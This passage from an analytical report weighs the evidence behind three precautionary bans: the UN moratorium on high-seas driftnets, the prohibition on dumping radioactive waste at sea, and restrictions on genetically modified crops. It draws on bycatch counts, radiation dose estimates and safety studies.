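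The sponsors of the 1991 resolution first proposed a stronger claim about the science. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Second Committee* (1991), the first draft from the United States and its co-sponsors declared that states reviewing the data "have concluded that this practice has major adverse impacts". In the final version, those states had only "failed to conclude" that the practice had no such impacts. Japan proposed a rival draft that kept the 1989 exception, but withdrew it after the committee adopted the other text. The change in wording suggests that governments could agree on a ban but not on whether anyone had demonstrated serious harm.

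### What the observers counted

Experts at a 1990 FAO consultation thought that Japanese driftnets were probably not doing much damage to salmon, since salmon catches in the fish's home countries were at historic highs. The foreword to a legal study by FAO (1991) nevertheless states that the real impact of driftnet fishing "has still to be determined".

The best data came from scientific observers whom Japan, the United States and Canada placed on Japanese squid boats. In 1989 they worked on 32 boats and recorded the catch from 1,402 net sets, totalling about 71,000 kilometres of netting. That was roughly 4 percent of the netting the Japanese fleet had used the year before. FAO's review multiplied the observed catch rates by an estimated three million kilometres of netting for the Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese squid fleets together.

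| Species | Caught on observed sets, 1989 | Rough total for all squid fleets, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern right whale dolphin | 455 | 19,000 |
| Pacific white-sided dolphin | 254 | 11,000 |
| Dall's porpoise | 141 | 6,000 |
| Northern fur seal | 208, of which 128 released alive | 8,700, of which 5,400 released alive |
| Dark shearwaters (seabirds) | 8,438 | 355,000 |
| Albatrosses | 539 | 22,000 |
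| Sea turtles | 22 | 900 |
| Blue shark | 58,100 | 2.4 million |
| Pomfret (a fish that crews mostly discarded) | 1.4 million | 60 million |

FAO's review calls these totals "initial approximations". Nobody knew how much net the Korean and Taiwanese boats used, so the review inferred it from their squid catches, which makes about 40 percent of the three million kilometres a guess. Catch rates also varied from year to year. Observers recorded 4.3 right whale dolphins per 1,000 kilometres of net in 1988 and 6.4 in 1989. Using the 1988 rate would reduce the total for that species from 19,000 to about 13,000.

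Observer coverage improved in 1990. The plan for that season, included in a US Marine Mammal Commission compendium, called for 74 observers on 74 squid boats to watch about 4,380 sets. If the fleet fished as often as in 1988, they would have seen about one set in seven. *Incidental catch of marine birds in the North Pacific high seas driftnet fisheries in 1990* (1993) estimates from the new data that driftnets took about 416,000 seabirds that year, 80 percent of them in the Japanese squid fishery. FAO's rough figures for 1989 add up to a little over 380,000. The two estimates share some weaknesses, since the later one treats the observed sets as a random sample of all the driftnet fisheries, but their similarity makes it unlikely that either is far off.

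The observers' data did not support some of the claims campaigners and politicians had made. EBSCO's *United Nations Bans the Use of Drift Nets* repeats an estimate that driftnets drowned between 300,000 and one million dolphins in the 1989–90 season. FAO's figures imply about 36,000 dolphins and porpoises in the North Pacific squid fishery, by far the largest of its kind. Americans had also feared that squid boats were taking their salmon, a main reason Congress had demanded monitoring in 1987. The observers saw only 79 salmon in the 1989 season, which implies about 3,000 for all the fleets. Boats would hardly have fished illegally for salmon with an observer on board, but the licensed squid fishery was clearly not a serious threat to salmon.

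### The objection that the science did not support a ban

Burke, Freeberg and Miles (1994), three scholars at the University of Washington, made the most thorough criticism of the resolutions. In *United Nations Resolutions on Driftnet Fishing*, they argued that the General Assembly had acted without the support of the best scientific evidence, which the law of the sea requires as the basis for conservation measures on the high seas. They also objected that it had singled out one type of gear, whereas fishery managers usually limit the catch of each species to what a fishery can safely take, whatever gear the boats use. They called the resolutions "an unsustainable precedent" because, if states can ban a fishing method without showing that it depletes a population, they can ban almost any method.

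Japan had presented much of the evidence for this view while the Assembly was still debating. Yoshio Hatano (1991), in *Letter dated 14 November 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Japan*, described a meeting in Sidney, British Columbia, that June, at which scientists from six fishing and coastal economies reviewed the observer data species by species. By his account, the scientists agreed that Japanese squid driftnets had no adverse impact on most of the species caught, but wanted more data on some. No scientist there said that the fishery had to stop at once to prevent irreparable damage.

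Hatano also compared driftnets with other gear. Unwanted animals made up 28 percent of the squid boats' catch, compared with 80 to 95 percent for many American shrimp trawlers in the Gulf of Mexico. Eastern Pacific tuna boats, which surround whole schools of fish with purse-seine nets, killed about 50,000 dolphins in 1990, more than twice as many as the North Pacific driftnets. He argued that if driftnets were too wasteful to permit, the ban's supporters should first close their own fisheries.

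Hatano was defending his country's fleet, and some of his evidence was selective. He said, for instance, that crews released 80 to 90 percent of the turtles alive, but at least six of the 22 that observers recorded in 1989 had drowned. His comparison with other gear shows that governments were inconsistent, but not that driftnets were safe, because a fishery that wastes little of its catch can still endanger a species.

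The regulation of tuna boats gives the critics better support. In 1992 the countries involved agreed to limit dolphin deaths and put observers on the large boats, and within a few years the number of dolphins killed had fallen below 5,000 a year without a ban on the nets. But a purse-seine crew can see the dolphins and let them out before hauling in the tuna, while a driftnet hangs unwatched in the dark for hours.

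### Why the burden fell on the fishing states

Supporters of the ban replied that the fishing states had to show that their nets were safe. The 1989 resolution had already moved toward this requirement by making the moratorium the default.

Critics could fairly answer that nobody can prove the complete absence of harm. Mangel (1993), in *Effects of High-Seas Driftnet Fisheries on the Northern Right Whale Dolphin*, offered a more reasonable version of the requirement, based on statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A survey with low power will usually find no decline even if the population has fallen by half, so its result is no evidence of safety. Mangel argued that countries claiming their nets did no harm, or that they could manage it, should have to show that their data could have revealed a problem. Nobody had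 yet done this calculation for driftnets.

The population surveys of the time would have failed such a test. Buckland, Cattanach and Hobbs (1993), in *Abundance estimates of Pacific white-sided dolphin, northern right whale dolphin, Dall's porpoise and northern fur seal*, estimated that there were about 931,000 Pacific white-sided dolphins, with an uncertainty range of roughly 200,000 to over four million. With estimates that imprecise, the population could have halved without anyone detecting it.

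Mangel also doubted that the fishing states could have met the 1989 condition. Dolphins travel in groups, and a net may drown much of a group at once. The 1989 average of one right whale dolphin for every three sets therefore does not show the more damaging events, in which a pod or family disappears overnight. Because catches are so uneven, observers must also watch many more sets to get a reliable total. Mangel could see no way to run the fishery without these mass catches.

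*Preliminary report of a squid subsurface driftnet experiment in the north Pacific* (Hayase and Yatsu, 1993) describes a Japanese trial in the summer of 1991, in which six boats set some nets two metres below the surface. The lower nets caught far fewer seabirds, as expected, since the birds mostly get caught near the surface. They also caught much less squid, and the results for dolphins, fur seals and turtles differed widely from boat to boat. Lower nets might have been acceptable if seabirds had been the only concern, but one summer's trial gave no assurance that they would protect dolphins.

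### Which populations the nets endangered

The case against driftnets is strongest for the northern right whale dolphin. Mangel calculated that its population had fallen to between 24 and 73 percent of its 1978 level, depending on which estimate of the surviving population was correct. Buckland and colleagues estimated that only 68,000 were left. If so, the fishery was catching more than a quarter of them each year, at 19,000 a year, which no dolphin population can survive for long. Other estimates were much higher, but even with eight times as many dolphins, the fishery would have been catching about 3.5 percent a year. American regulators generally assume that dolphin populations can grow by at most about 4 percent a year, and more slowly when they are near their natural size. The catch was probably unsustainable even on an optimistic estimate of the population, though the estimate of the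 catch is also rough.

The evidence is weaker for the other two common small cetaceans (the group that includes dolphins and porpoises). The squid fleets caught about 1 percent of Pacific white-sided dolphins each year by the central population estimate, or about 5 percent by the lowest. They caught about half a percent of an estimated 1.2 million Dall's porpoises. Dall's porpoises also died in salmon nets, and Japanese hunters harpooned tens of thousands of them a year in the late 1980s, so the squid fishery was a minor part of any danger to them.

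Driftnets probably did not threaten the survival of the seabird species they killed most. Sooty and short-tailed shearwaters number in the tens of millions, so even 355,000 deaths a year would have been a small percentage of their populations. Albatrosses were more vulnerable because they breed slowly and longline fisheries were killing them too. Nobody knows how much of the pressure on albatrosses came from driftnets.

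Changes after 1992 should be a better test, since ending most of the catch should have allowed any depleted population to grow. Two changes fit the view that driftnets had done real damage. *North Pacific Blue Shark Stock Assessment* (Kleiber et al., 2009) found that blue sharks declined in the 1980s and then recovered to above their earlier level. Loggerheads, which made up most of the turtles that driftnets killed, nested in Japan in very low numbers in the late 1990s and in much larger numbers later. Young loggerheads take decades to mature, so if more of them began to survive in 1993, nesting would have increased only years later. But Japan also protected its nesting beaches and longline fleets changed their methods, so the ban can explain only part of the recovery.

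The fur seals did not recover after the ban. Their main colonies, on Alaska's Pribilof Islands, began a long decline in the late 1990s, years after the nets were gone, so driftnets can't have caused it. Even before the ban, the nets had killed few fur seals compared with a population of around a million.

Nobody has a good before-and-after comparison for the right whale dolphin, the species that matters most to the argument. Regular American surveys since 1991 have covered the waters off the West Coast, at the edge of its range. Conservationists do not now consider it threatened, but that could be because the ban rescued it or because it was never in danger.

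The driftnet ban ended some of the research that could have tested it. The observer programme ran for three full seasons, too few to separate a trend from the effects of warm and cold years, and ended with the fishery. Scientists could still have counted live dolphins from research ships, but once the driftnet boats were gone, governments had little reason to pay for surveys of the open ocean.

### Tuna gillnets in the Indian Ocean

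Boats from Iran, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and other countries have continued to catch tuna with large drifting gillnets in the Indian Ocean, in coastal waters and sometimes on the high seas. The boats are smaller than those of the old squid fleet, but there are thousands of them, and for decades hardly anyone counted what else they caught.

Charles Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Cetacean bycatch in Indian Ocean tuna gillnet fisheries*, combined ten sampling programmes from Australia, Sri Lanka, India and Pakistan. They estimated that the fisheries had caught 4.1 million dolphins and other small cetaceans between 1950 and 2018, peaking at almost 100,000 a year in 2004–06. The catch had since fallen by more than 15 percent, although the boats were fishing more. The researchers took this as a sign that fewer dolphins were left, and suggested that numbers might be down to 13 percent of their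 level before the fishery.

The 13 percent figure is very uncertain. Iran has the largest gillnet catch of tuna but contributed none of the samples, and the estimate relies on catch rates rather than surveys of living dolphins. Some crews may have begun throwing dead dolphins overboard as laws against landing them became stricter, which would look like a decline in the population. However, the total catch estimate leaves out most animals that crews never brought ashore, so the true number could be considerably higher. The species and boats also differ from those of the North Pacific. Even so, the study is good evidence that a large driftnet fishery can continue for decades while killing dolphins on a scale few populations could withstand.

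Later work in the same ocean also strengthens the argument for a milder measure than a ban. Jeremy Kiszka and colleagues (2021), in *Setting the net lower*, analysed records kept by the crews of Pakistani tuna boats. Nets set two metres below the surface caught nearly 80 percent fewer cetaceans than nets at the surface, without a significant loss of tuna. These results are much more encouraging than those of the Japanese trial of 1991. The squid fleets might have achieved a similar reduction with a few more years of experiments, though they would have had to accept a smaller squid catch. Right whale dolphins might also have kept dying at an unsustainable rate during those years.

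The driftnet ban has been largely vindicated in the sense that the fishery, at its size in the late 1980s, was probably depleting at least one species of dolphin and perhaps some sharks and turtles. This conclusion is moderately firm, but scientists are much more confident about CFCs. The evidence doesn't show that driftnets endangered most of the species they caught, and the scientists at Sidney seem to have been right about many of those species. The evidence also doesn't show that only a complete ban would have worked.

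### What the ban cost the fishing fleets

The ban ended most high-seas driftnet fishing. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan withdrew their fleets by the end of 1992, partly because of the threat of American trade sanctions. But the US Coast Guard caught two Chinese boats using driftnets south of Alaska in May 1993, and European countries argued for years before the EU agreed in 1998 to prohibit its boats from using them starting in 2002, according to EBSCO.

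Huppert and Mittleman (1993), in *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing*, studied the three Asian fleets as they closed down. The fleets grew from 592 boats in 1980 to 782 in 1988, then shrank to 629 by 1992 as boats and crews aged, Japanese wages rose and the threat of sanctions grew. In their best years they caught up to 300,000 tonnes of squid, and the boats with wider mesh caught about 50,000 tonnes of tuna and other large fish. Owners could scrap their boats, move to another fishery or convert to another way of catching squid. Japan paid compensation, but Huppert and Mittleman still expected owners to face hardship and fishing ports to lose jobs.

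The ban probably hurt Korean boats more than Japanese ones. FAO's figures imply that the average Japanese squid boat spent only about 72 days driftnetting in 1986, while the average Korean boat spent about 175, and many of the Japanese boats had licences for other fisheries. A full estimate of the loss would have to subtract what the boats and crews earned elsewhere and include any damage they did in other fisheries, such as adding to overfishing.

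Fishermen could still catch the squid by jigging, attracting them with bright lights and hooking them on lines. Jigging catches very few dolphins or birds, but Japanese crews had taken up driftnets because the nets caught more squid for the same effort. Chinese boats began jigging for the same squid in the North Pacific soon after the ban, and in good years they landed around 100,000 tonnes. Consumers therefore lost much less squid than the Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese fleets did.

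## Radioactive waste at sea: evidence before and after the ban

Governments had much better estimates of the danger when they banned the dumping of radioactive waste at sea than when they banned high-seas driftnets, which they did before anyone had reliable dolphin counts. The estimated danger to people from the waste was very small.

### What countries dumped and where

The United States began dumping radioactive waste in 1946, off California. Over the next 48 years, 13 countries put about 140 petabecquerels into the sea, as Sjoblom and Linsley report in *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (1994). A becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion becquerels.

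| Region | Countries | Radioactivity dumped | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | Soviet Union | 90 PBq | Reactors, some with damaged fuel |
| North-east Atlantic | Eight European countries, mainly Britain | 42 PBq | Packaged low-level waste |
| North-west Atlantic | United States | 2.9 PBq | Low-level waste and a reactor vessel |
| Pacific | Mainly the Soviet Union and the United States | 1.3 PBq | Solid and liquid low-level waste |

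Most of the radioactivity dumped in the Arctic came from six submarine reactors and part of an icebreaker reactor, which the Soviet Union sank in the Kara Sea with damaged fuel inside. The London Convention had banned the dumping of such high-level waste from the start. In 1993 its parties had to decide whether to ban the dumping of less radioactive waste too, most of which had gone into the north-east Atlantic.

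That waste came from power stations, hospitals, laboratories and dismantled nuclear plants. European countries packed it in containers and dropped it in water 3,000 to 5,000 metres deep. *2026 NODSSUM research cruise to historic dump site of low-level radioactive waste* (2026), a bulletin from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, explains that the containers had to reach the seabed intact and hold the waste while its short-lived substances decayed. The countries expected the rest to leak out slowly and disperse.

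How much the delay helps depends on how quickly a substance decays. Half of any cobalt-60 decays in 5.3 years, so a drum dumped in 1982 now contains about 0.3 percent of its original cobalt-60. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to fall by half, so for it and other long-lived substances, the plan depended almost entirely on dilution.

### The evidence before the ban

In 1983 the parties to the London Convention voted for a voluntary moratorium on dumping while experts reviewed its safety. They extended the suspension in 1985, and in November 1993 they voted for a permanent ban, with five abstentions.

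In 1985 the experts reported that, under accepted principles of radiation protection, there were "no scientific or technical grounds" for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. The parties summed up the report more cautiously, agreeing that it had shown neither that dumping low-level waste was dangerous to the environment nor that it was harmless.

These two statements are compatible because the experts compared the sea with the alternatives, while the parties asked whether dumping was safe in itself. No disposal method could fully pass the parties' test, since a burial site on land may leak too. The parties nevertheless asked for a further assessment of whether anyone could prove dumping harmless, a standard close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

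The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, supervised the European dumping in the Atlantic. It had to reassess the site every five years, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Its 1985 *Review of the continued suitability of the dumping site for radioactive waste* found the site still radiologically suitable.

The OECD also ran a research programme on the Atlantic site and published the final report in 1995. According to OSPAR's summary, the programme found no evidence of environmental harm and calculated that doses to the public were 0.002 percent of the recommended limit. With a limit of one millisievert a year, that is 0.02 microsieverts a year. The average person receives about 2,400 microsieverts a year from natural sources, which amounts to 0.02 microsieverts in less than five minutes.

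Any such figure depends on models of how fast the containers corrode, where currents carry the contents, how much builds up in seafood and how much of that seafood people eat. The figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and perhaps by a hundred, but it would have to be 50,000 times too low for doses to reach the recommended limit.

In 1986 the parties set up a second panel to consider the political, legal, economic and social issues as well as the science. It worked for seven years without settling the argument. Its scientific group reached conclusions so ambiguous that governments on opposite sides cited them in 1993. Sjoblom and Linsley blame the group's difficulties on the entrenched positions of many participants. They write that none of the technical evidence the group received pointed to a significant radiological impact from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste.

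Sjoblom and Linsley worked for the IAEA, which had written the rules for proper dumping, so they had some stake in the answer. Their conclusion also leaves out the Soviet Union, which ignored those rules. But the OECD programme reached a similar conclusion about the Atlantic. The panel's deadlock is poor evidence of scientific doubt, because its members disagreed mainly about how much proof of safety to demand.

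### The study required after 25 years

The parties had promised a scientific study of the banned waste within 25 years, by 2019. The literature review prepared for that study concluded that the evidence available in 1993 had already shown that the harm was neither widespread nor severe, and that more research would hardly affect the decision. Similarly, OSPAR's summary of the Atlantic evidence reports that scientists have detected releases of some radioactive substances in the dumping areas, but at levels too low to matter for health.

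The ban is therefore a poor example of a decision made under uncertainty, because governments knew roughly how large the danger to people was and banned dumping mainly for other reasons. Option value cannot justify the ban either if no plausible finding would lead the parties to allow dumping again.

The amendment asks only for a scientific study, which researchers can do from published work without visiting the dump sites. Ben Abdellah Aghzout, Busato and colleagues write in *Étude de la radioactivité du plancher océanique dans la zone de dépôt* that the agreements provided for regular monitoring at the sites, but that nobody ever carried it out. The last monitoring expedition before the recent ones was in 1988.

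Ben Abdellah Aghzout and colleagues recently analysed sediment cores from that expedition and detected no artificial radioactive substances. This is only weak evidence that the drums had not leaked. The crew could not locate the drums precisely, so nobody knows how far from them they took the cores. The researchers also measured gamma rays, a method that is poor at detecting plutonium and cannot detect tritium. The cores are more useful as a record of the seabed's natural radioactivity, which scientists can compare with samples taken beside the drums.

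### The NODSSUM expeditions

Scientists returned to the site in 2025 with NODSSUM, a project led by CNRS, the French national research centre. An underwater robot mapped 3,355 drums over 163 square kilometres, according to IN2P3's *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic*. That area is little more than 1 percent of the dumping zone. The team also collected 5,000 litres of water, 345 seabed cores and 34 fish and crustaceans.

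In 2026 a crewed submersible made 20 dives to depths of more than 4,700 metres. CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* reports that several drums were badly decayed and some had leaked. Instruments detected more radioactivity than scientists would expect there, but the levels were low enough for the team to handle the samples without major precautions.

Some of the drums' contents have clearly escaped. Escartin and Chardon (2026), in *Que deviennent les fûts de déchets radioactifs immergés dans l'Atlantique ?*, report that instruments detected cobalt-60 and niobium-94, which are specific to this waste. The instruments also detected caesium-137 and americium-241, which nuclear weapons tests spread around the world, but in much larger amounts than those tests would have left there.

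The containers were meant to leak eventually, so leakage alone does not show that anyone misjudged the danger. It does not confirm the earlier estimates either, because those depend on how fast the substances escape and where they go, which cannot be determined from photographs of rusty drums. The Week's headline *200K barrels of radioactive waste are leaking in the Atlantic* goes well beyond the findings, since the scientists have inspected only several dozen drums up close.

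Conditions around those drums are probably worse than around the average drum, because the team sent the submersible to places where the robot had photographed damaged drums and where the 2025 sediment samples had been most radioactive. This was a sensible way to look for contamination, but Subatech's *NODSSUM*, an account by one of the laboratories involved, reports that the team had so far detected no significant contamination of the environment.

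The dumped waste is unlikely to harm the sea as a whole. The dumping zone covers about 14,500 square kilometres. If all the radioactivity ever dumped in the north-east Atlantic escaped at once, without any decay, and mixed only with the water above that zone, each litre would gain about 0.6 becquerels. A litre of ordinary seawater already contains about 12, nearly all from natural potassium. The actual increase should be far smaller, because the waste has been decaying for decades and currents carry away whatever escapes.

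This calculation is much less informative about animals living on the drums. Some substances stick to sediment instead of spreading through the water, and a becquerel of plutonium inside an animal does far more damage than a becquerel of potassium. Anemones, sponges and crabs have settled on the drums, which are among the few hard surfaces on a muddy plain. Escartin and Chardon think this may help radioactive substances pass into living things, with unknown consequences. Radiation experts in the 1980s concentrated on people and generally assumed that rules strict enough to protect them would protect other species too. That assumption is weakest here because few people eat anything from 4,700 metres down.

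The laboratory analyses should show how much radioactivity these animals have absorbed. In October 2026, La Nación's *200.000 barriles radiactivos fueron lanzados al Atlántico durante 40 años* (2026) reported that the effects on marine life had not yet been determined. The results could reveal damage close to the drums, but they would have to be extraordinary to show a danger to the wider ocean or to people.

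### Why governments banned it anyway

The best argument for the ban was about fairness. Sjoblom and Linsley write that much of the pressure for it came from smaller countries that did no dumping. Those countries received none of the electricity and none of the savings, but they shared the sea. By the time of the ban, regional treaties had already closed the Baltic, the Mediterranean, the Black Sea and parts of the Pacific to radioactive waste. People may reasonably object to a risk that someone else imposes on them for profit, even if the estimated dose is very small.

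Many governments also had good reason to distrust countries that dumped waste. The Soviet Union joined the London Convention in 1976 but kept secretly dumping radioactive waste of every level, in shallower water than the IAEA recommended and outside the approved areas. In 1981 it scuttled a submarine with two fuelled reactors aboard. Russia dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan in October 1993, weeks before the vote. A total ban is easier to police than a permit system because inspectors do not have to establish what is in a container or whether the ship is in the right place.

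But the Soviet Union had broken existing rules, so its secret dumping was mainly a reason for better inspection. The wider ban did not bind Russia at first. Most of the countries that gave up a practice their experts considered safe had followed the rules.

Supporters of the ban could also argue that dumping small amounts would set a precedent for dumping larger ones. Dumping in the north-east Atlantic had grown to between 5 and 7 PBq a year by the early 1980s. Japan had announced plans to start dumping low-level waste in the ocean, and the United States was considering resuming ocean dumping. If the Atlantic dumping had continued at its peak rate until 2026, the site would have received six to eight times as much radioactivity as it did. If doses to people had risen in proportion, they would still have been less than 0.02 percent of the recommended limit. The precedent argument is therefore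 stronger if the fear is that countries would have moved on to more dangerous waste, or that poorly regulated countries would have started dumping too.

Greenpeace's *1993* (2011), a short history of its campaign, calls dumping radioactive waste at sea a major threat to the environment and a potential risk to the health of millions. The evidence on packaged waste in the Atlantic does not support this, but Greenpeace was also describing the waste that nuclear plants discharge directly into the sea. The ban stopped countries from dropping drums in the deep ocean, but they could still release liquid waste through pipelines on the coast, where people fish and swim.

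### What it cost to keep the waste on land

After countries stopped dumping, they had to store the waste or bury it on land. The burden fell mainly on a few, because Britain had dumped 83 percent of the radioactivity that European countries put into the Atlantic, Switzerland 10 percent and Belgium 5 percent.

The extra cost is hard to separate from the rest of what the countries that had dumped waste at sea spent on nuclear waste. They would have needed sites on land anyway for waste that was too radioactive or too bulky to dump. The ban also came in 1993, ten years into the moratorium, when they had already had to make other arrangements. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the moratorium, and the ban removed the chance to save money later by resuming dumping.

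European countries dumped a little over 150,000 tonnes of material at sea between 1949 and 1982. If disposal on land had cost $5,000 a tonne more than dumping, a figure invented here for illustration, disposing of the same amount on land would have cost an extra $750 million, or about $23 million a year. At ten times that price difference, the extra cost would have been about $230 million a year, which is substantial but still small for a group of rich countries with nuclear industries.

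The behaviour of other countries also suggests that the cost was bearable. France dumped waste in the Atlantic only from 1967 to 1969, and the United States stopped dumping there in 1967. Both went on to build very large nuclear industries. If sea dumping had been much cheaper than every alternative, they would have had a strong reason to continue.

Besides the expense, keeping waste on land means that people have to transport, guard and inspect it, and a leak may reach groundwater or a nearby town. The ban therefore exchanged one small risk for another, as Graham and Wiener would expect. The 1985 experts' finding suggests that neither option was clearly safer. One important advantage of keeping waste on land is that people can check it and move it if something goes wrong, whereas nobody can realistically recover 200,000 corroding drums from the bottom of the Atlantic.

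### Whether the ban was overcautious

"Overcautious" is a fair description of the ban if the test is whether the feared harm was real. The highest estimated dose, 0.02 microsieverts a year, carries a yearly fatal cancer risk of about one in a billion, on the standard assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose. If everyone in the world received that dose, it would cause about eight deaths a year, and almost everyone receives much less. The ban probably meets Hansen and Tickner's standard for a false positive on human health, but the question of harm to life on the deep seabed should stay open until the NODSSUM results arrive.

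The ban prevented dumping, though it prevented little harm. The moratorium had already stopped the European ships, but it was voluntary, and a country could have resumed dumping whenever land disposal became expensive or unpopular. The permanent ban made a return to dumping much less likely. It did not address the most dangerous material, the Soviet reactors, which were already on the seabed and had been illegal to dump since the 1970s.

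Whether the ban was worth its cost depends on how much weight people give to fairness and trust. It was almost certainly a poor way to spend money on health, since even a few million dollars a year would save far more lives if governments spent it on vaccines or road safety. But it may have been a reasonable settlement between countries that dumped and countries that did not. Eight European countries gave up a cheap option they could do without, and the others no longer had to trust them to use it carefully.

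## Genetically modified crops: evidence on safety and on the cost of delay

Countries that kept out genetically modified (GM) crops may have given up benefits that are harder to replace than sea dumping of radioactive waste, which could be stored on land instead. Those benefits include bigger harvests in places where many children are malnourished. Whether the countries had good reason depends on the measure and the crop, since "GM" only describes how breeders made a plant.

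### The measures and their legal force

| Measure | Legal form | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| EU moratorium, 1998–2004 | None (unwritten) | No new GM crops |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Treaty | Importing countries may refuse GM seed and other living GM organisms |
| Decision on sterile seeds, 2000 | Recommendation by the parties to the biodiversity convention | No field trials or sales without further evidence |
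| National cultivation bans | National law or policy | No planting of some or all GM crops |

The EU moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet maize. In 2006 the WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved, because no risk assessment supported them. It declined to decide whether GM crops were safe.

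The Cartagena Protocol is the only treaty of the four, and the United States, Canada and Argentina, three of the largest growers of GM crops, never joined it. The protocol may have mattered most in Africa. Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, report that Benin, Kenya, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda interpreted it as requiring a national biosafety law before they could approve a GM crop, although it allows exceptions. Ugandan scientists applied in 2000 to grow insect-resistant cotton and maize in small, confined trials. The authorities refused, partly because the country had no biosafety policy.

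In the same year, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field trials of seeds engineered to produce sterile plants until scientific data could justify the trials. Critics of these "terminator" seeds feared that farmers would have to buy new seed every year and that stray pollen would make neighbouring crops sterile. The recommendation is not binding, but the parties reaffirmed it in 2006 and no company has sold such seeds, so there is no field evidence about them. The seeds might have reduced the spread of engineered genes to wild relatives, another feared harm, because sterile plants cannot easily pass on their genes.

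National bans are the most common restriction today. Since 2015, EU law has let member states forbid the planting of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that it is dangerous. Evidence that the crop is safe does not refute those reasons. Seventeen countries soon banned planting throughout their territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom banned it in some regions. The same countries still import large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

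### Food safety

Many people feared that GM food would be toxic, cause allergies or do slow damage that nobody would notice for years. Researchers have looked for such effects for three decades and have not confirmed any from a crop on the market.

Some of this evidence was available while the EU moratorium was in force. In 2001 the European Commission reviewed 81 safety projects it had funded over 15 years and reported no new risks to health or the environment beyond the usual uncertainties of plant breeding. Its second review, *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010), covered more than 130 projects by over 500 research groups and concluded that genetic modification is no riskier in itself than conventional breeding. Both volumes are collections of project summaries, so they do not weight the studies by quality.

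A committee of the US National Academies examined about 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. The committee also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies had not risen in a pattern that GM food could explain. This crude comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one, such as the 30 or so cancers a year that American regulators once feared from saccharin.

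The committee criticised many of the animal studies as too small, the same objection Mangel raised to the dolphin surveys. The best-known study to report harm was also too small. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported tumours in rats that had eaten a herbicide-tolerant maize, but they used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper a year later, although another journal republished it. Kenya banned GM imports and cultivation within two months of the original publication, citing health concerns. The EU then paid for a larger two-year study of the same maize, which found no harm.

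In 2015 about 300 researchers signed the statement *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*. They correctly pointed out that nobody had followed the long-term health of people who eat GM food. Such a study would be very hard to do in North America, where nearly everyone eats some. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health at the University of the Philippines, told judges that studies from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse effects. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and, with an industry association, ran the event where she spoke, but her claim agrees with the National Academies' findings.

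This evidence covers crops that companies have sold. In the 1990s a seed company added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Tests showed that people allergic to the nuts would react to the beans, and the company dropped the project. Regulators therefore have good reason to test each new crop. Hansen and Tickner still classed GMOs as unresolved in 2013, but the evidence on the food safety of marketed crops now meets their "high confidence" standard.

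### Weeds, insects and wild plants

The environmental record is less reassuring. Most GM crops tolerate a weedkiller, produce an insecticidal protein from a soil bacterium, called Bt, or do both. These two traits have very different effects on the environment.

Herbicide tolerance has caused the clearest problem. Farmers could spray glyphosate over the growing crop, and many relied on it year after year, which allowed resistant weeds to survive and spread. Scientists confirmed glyphosate-resistant Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, in Georgia in 2005, and it has since spread through much of the American South and Midwest. Companies responded with crops that tolerate older weedkillers, including dicamba, which drifts easily. In 2017 dicamba damaged roughly 1.5 million hectares of American soybeans that lacked the tolerance trait. The underlying cause of resistance is heavy use of one chemical,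 which can occur without modified crops. Australian scientists found the first glyphosate-resistant weed in 1996, when Australia grew no glyphosate-tolerant crops.

Insects have also adapted to Bt, though not everywhere. *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) reviewed 73 cases, each covering one pest, one country and one Bt protein. In 26 cases the pest had become resistant enough to make the crop less effective, and in 30 it had not become less susceptible. Farmers can slow resistance by planting refuges, which are plots of non-Bt plants where susceptible insects survive and breed with resistant ones. Few Indian cotton growers did so, and the pink bollworm became resistant. American growers planted refuges and later released sterile moths, and the United States declared the same pest eradicated from its cotton in 2018.

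Pesticide use shows the same split between the two traits. Edward Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans*, compared thousands of farms from 1998 to 2011. Farmers who grew Bt maize used about 11 percent less insecticide than those who did not, while farmers who grew glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide by weight. Weight is a poor measure of harm, because some of the herbicides glyphosate replaced are more toxic.

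British scientists tested the effect on farmland wildlife before deciding whether to allow herbicide-tolerant crops. For each crop, they split about 60 fields, sowing half of each field with the GM variety and half with an ordinary one. The GM halves of the beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some of the insects that depend on them. The maize fields showed the opposite, mainly because farmers treated ordinary maize with a harsher weedkiller. The differences came from the spraying, not the added genes, but they still gave some support to the fear that Demont and colleagues tried to price in their sugar beet study.

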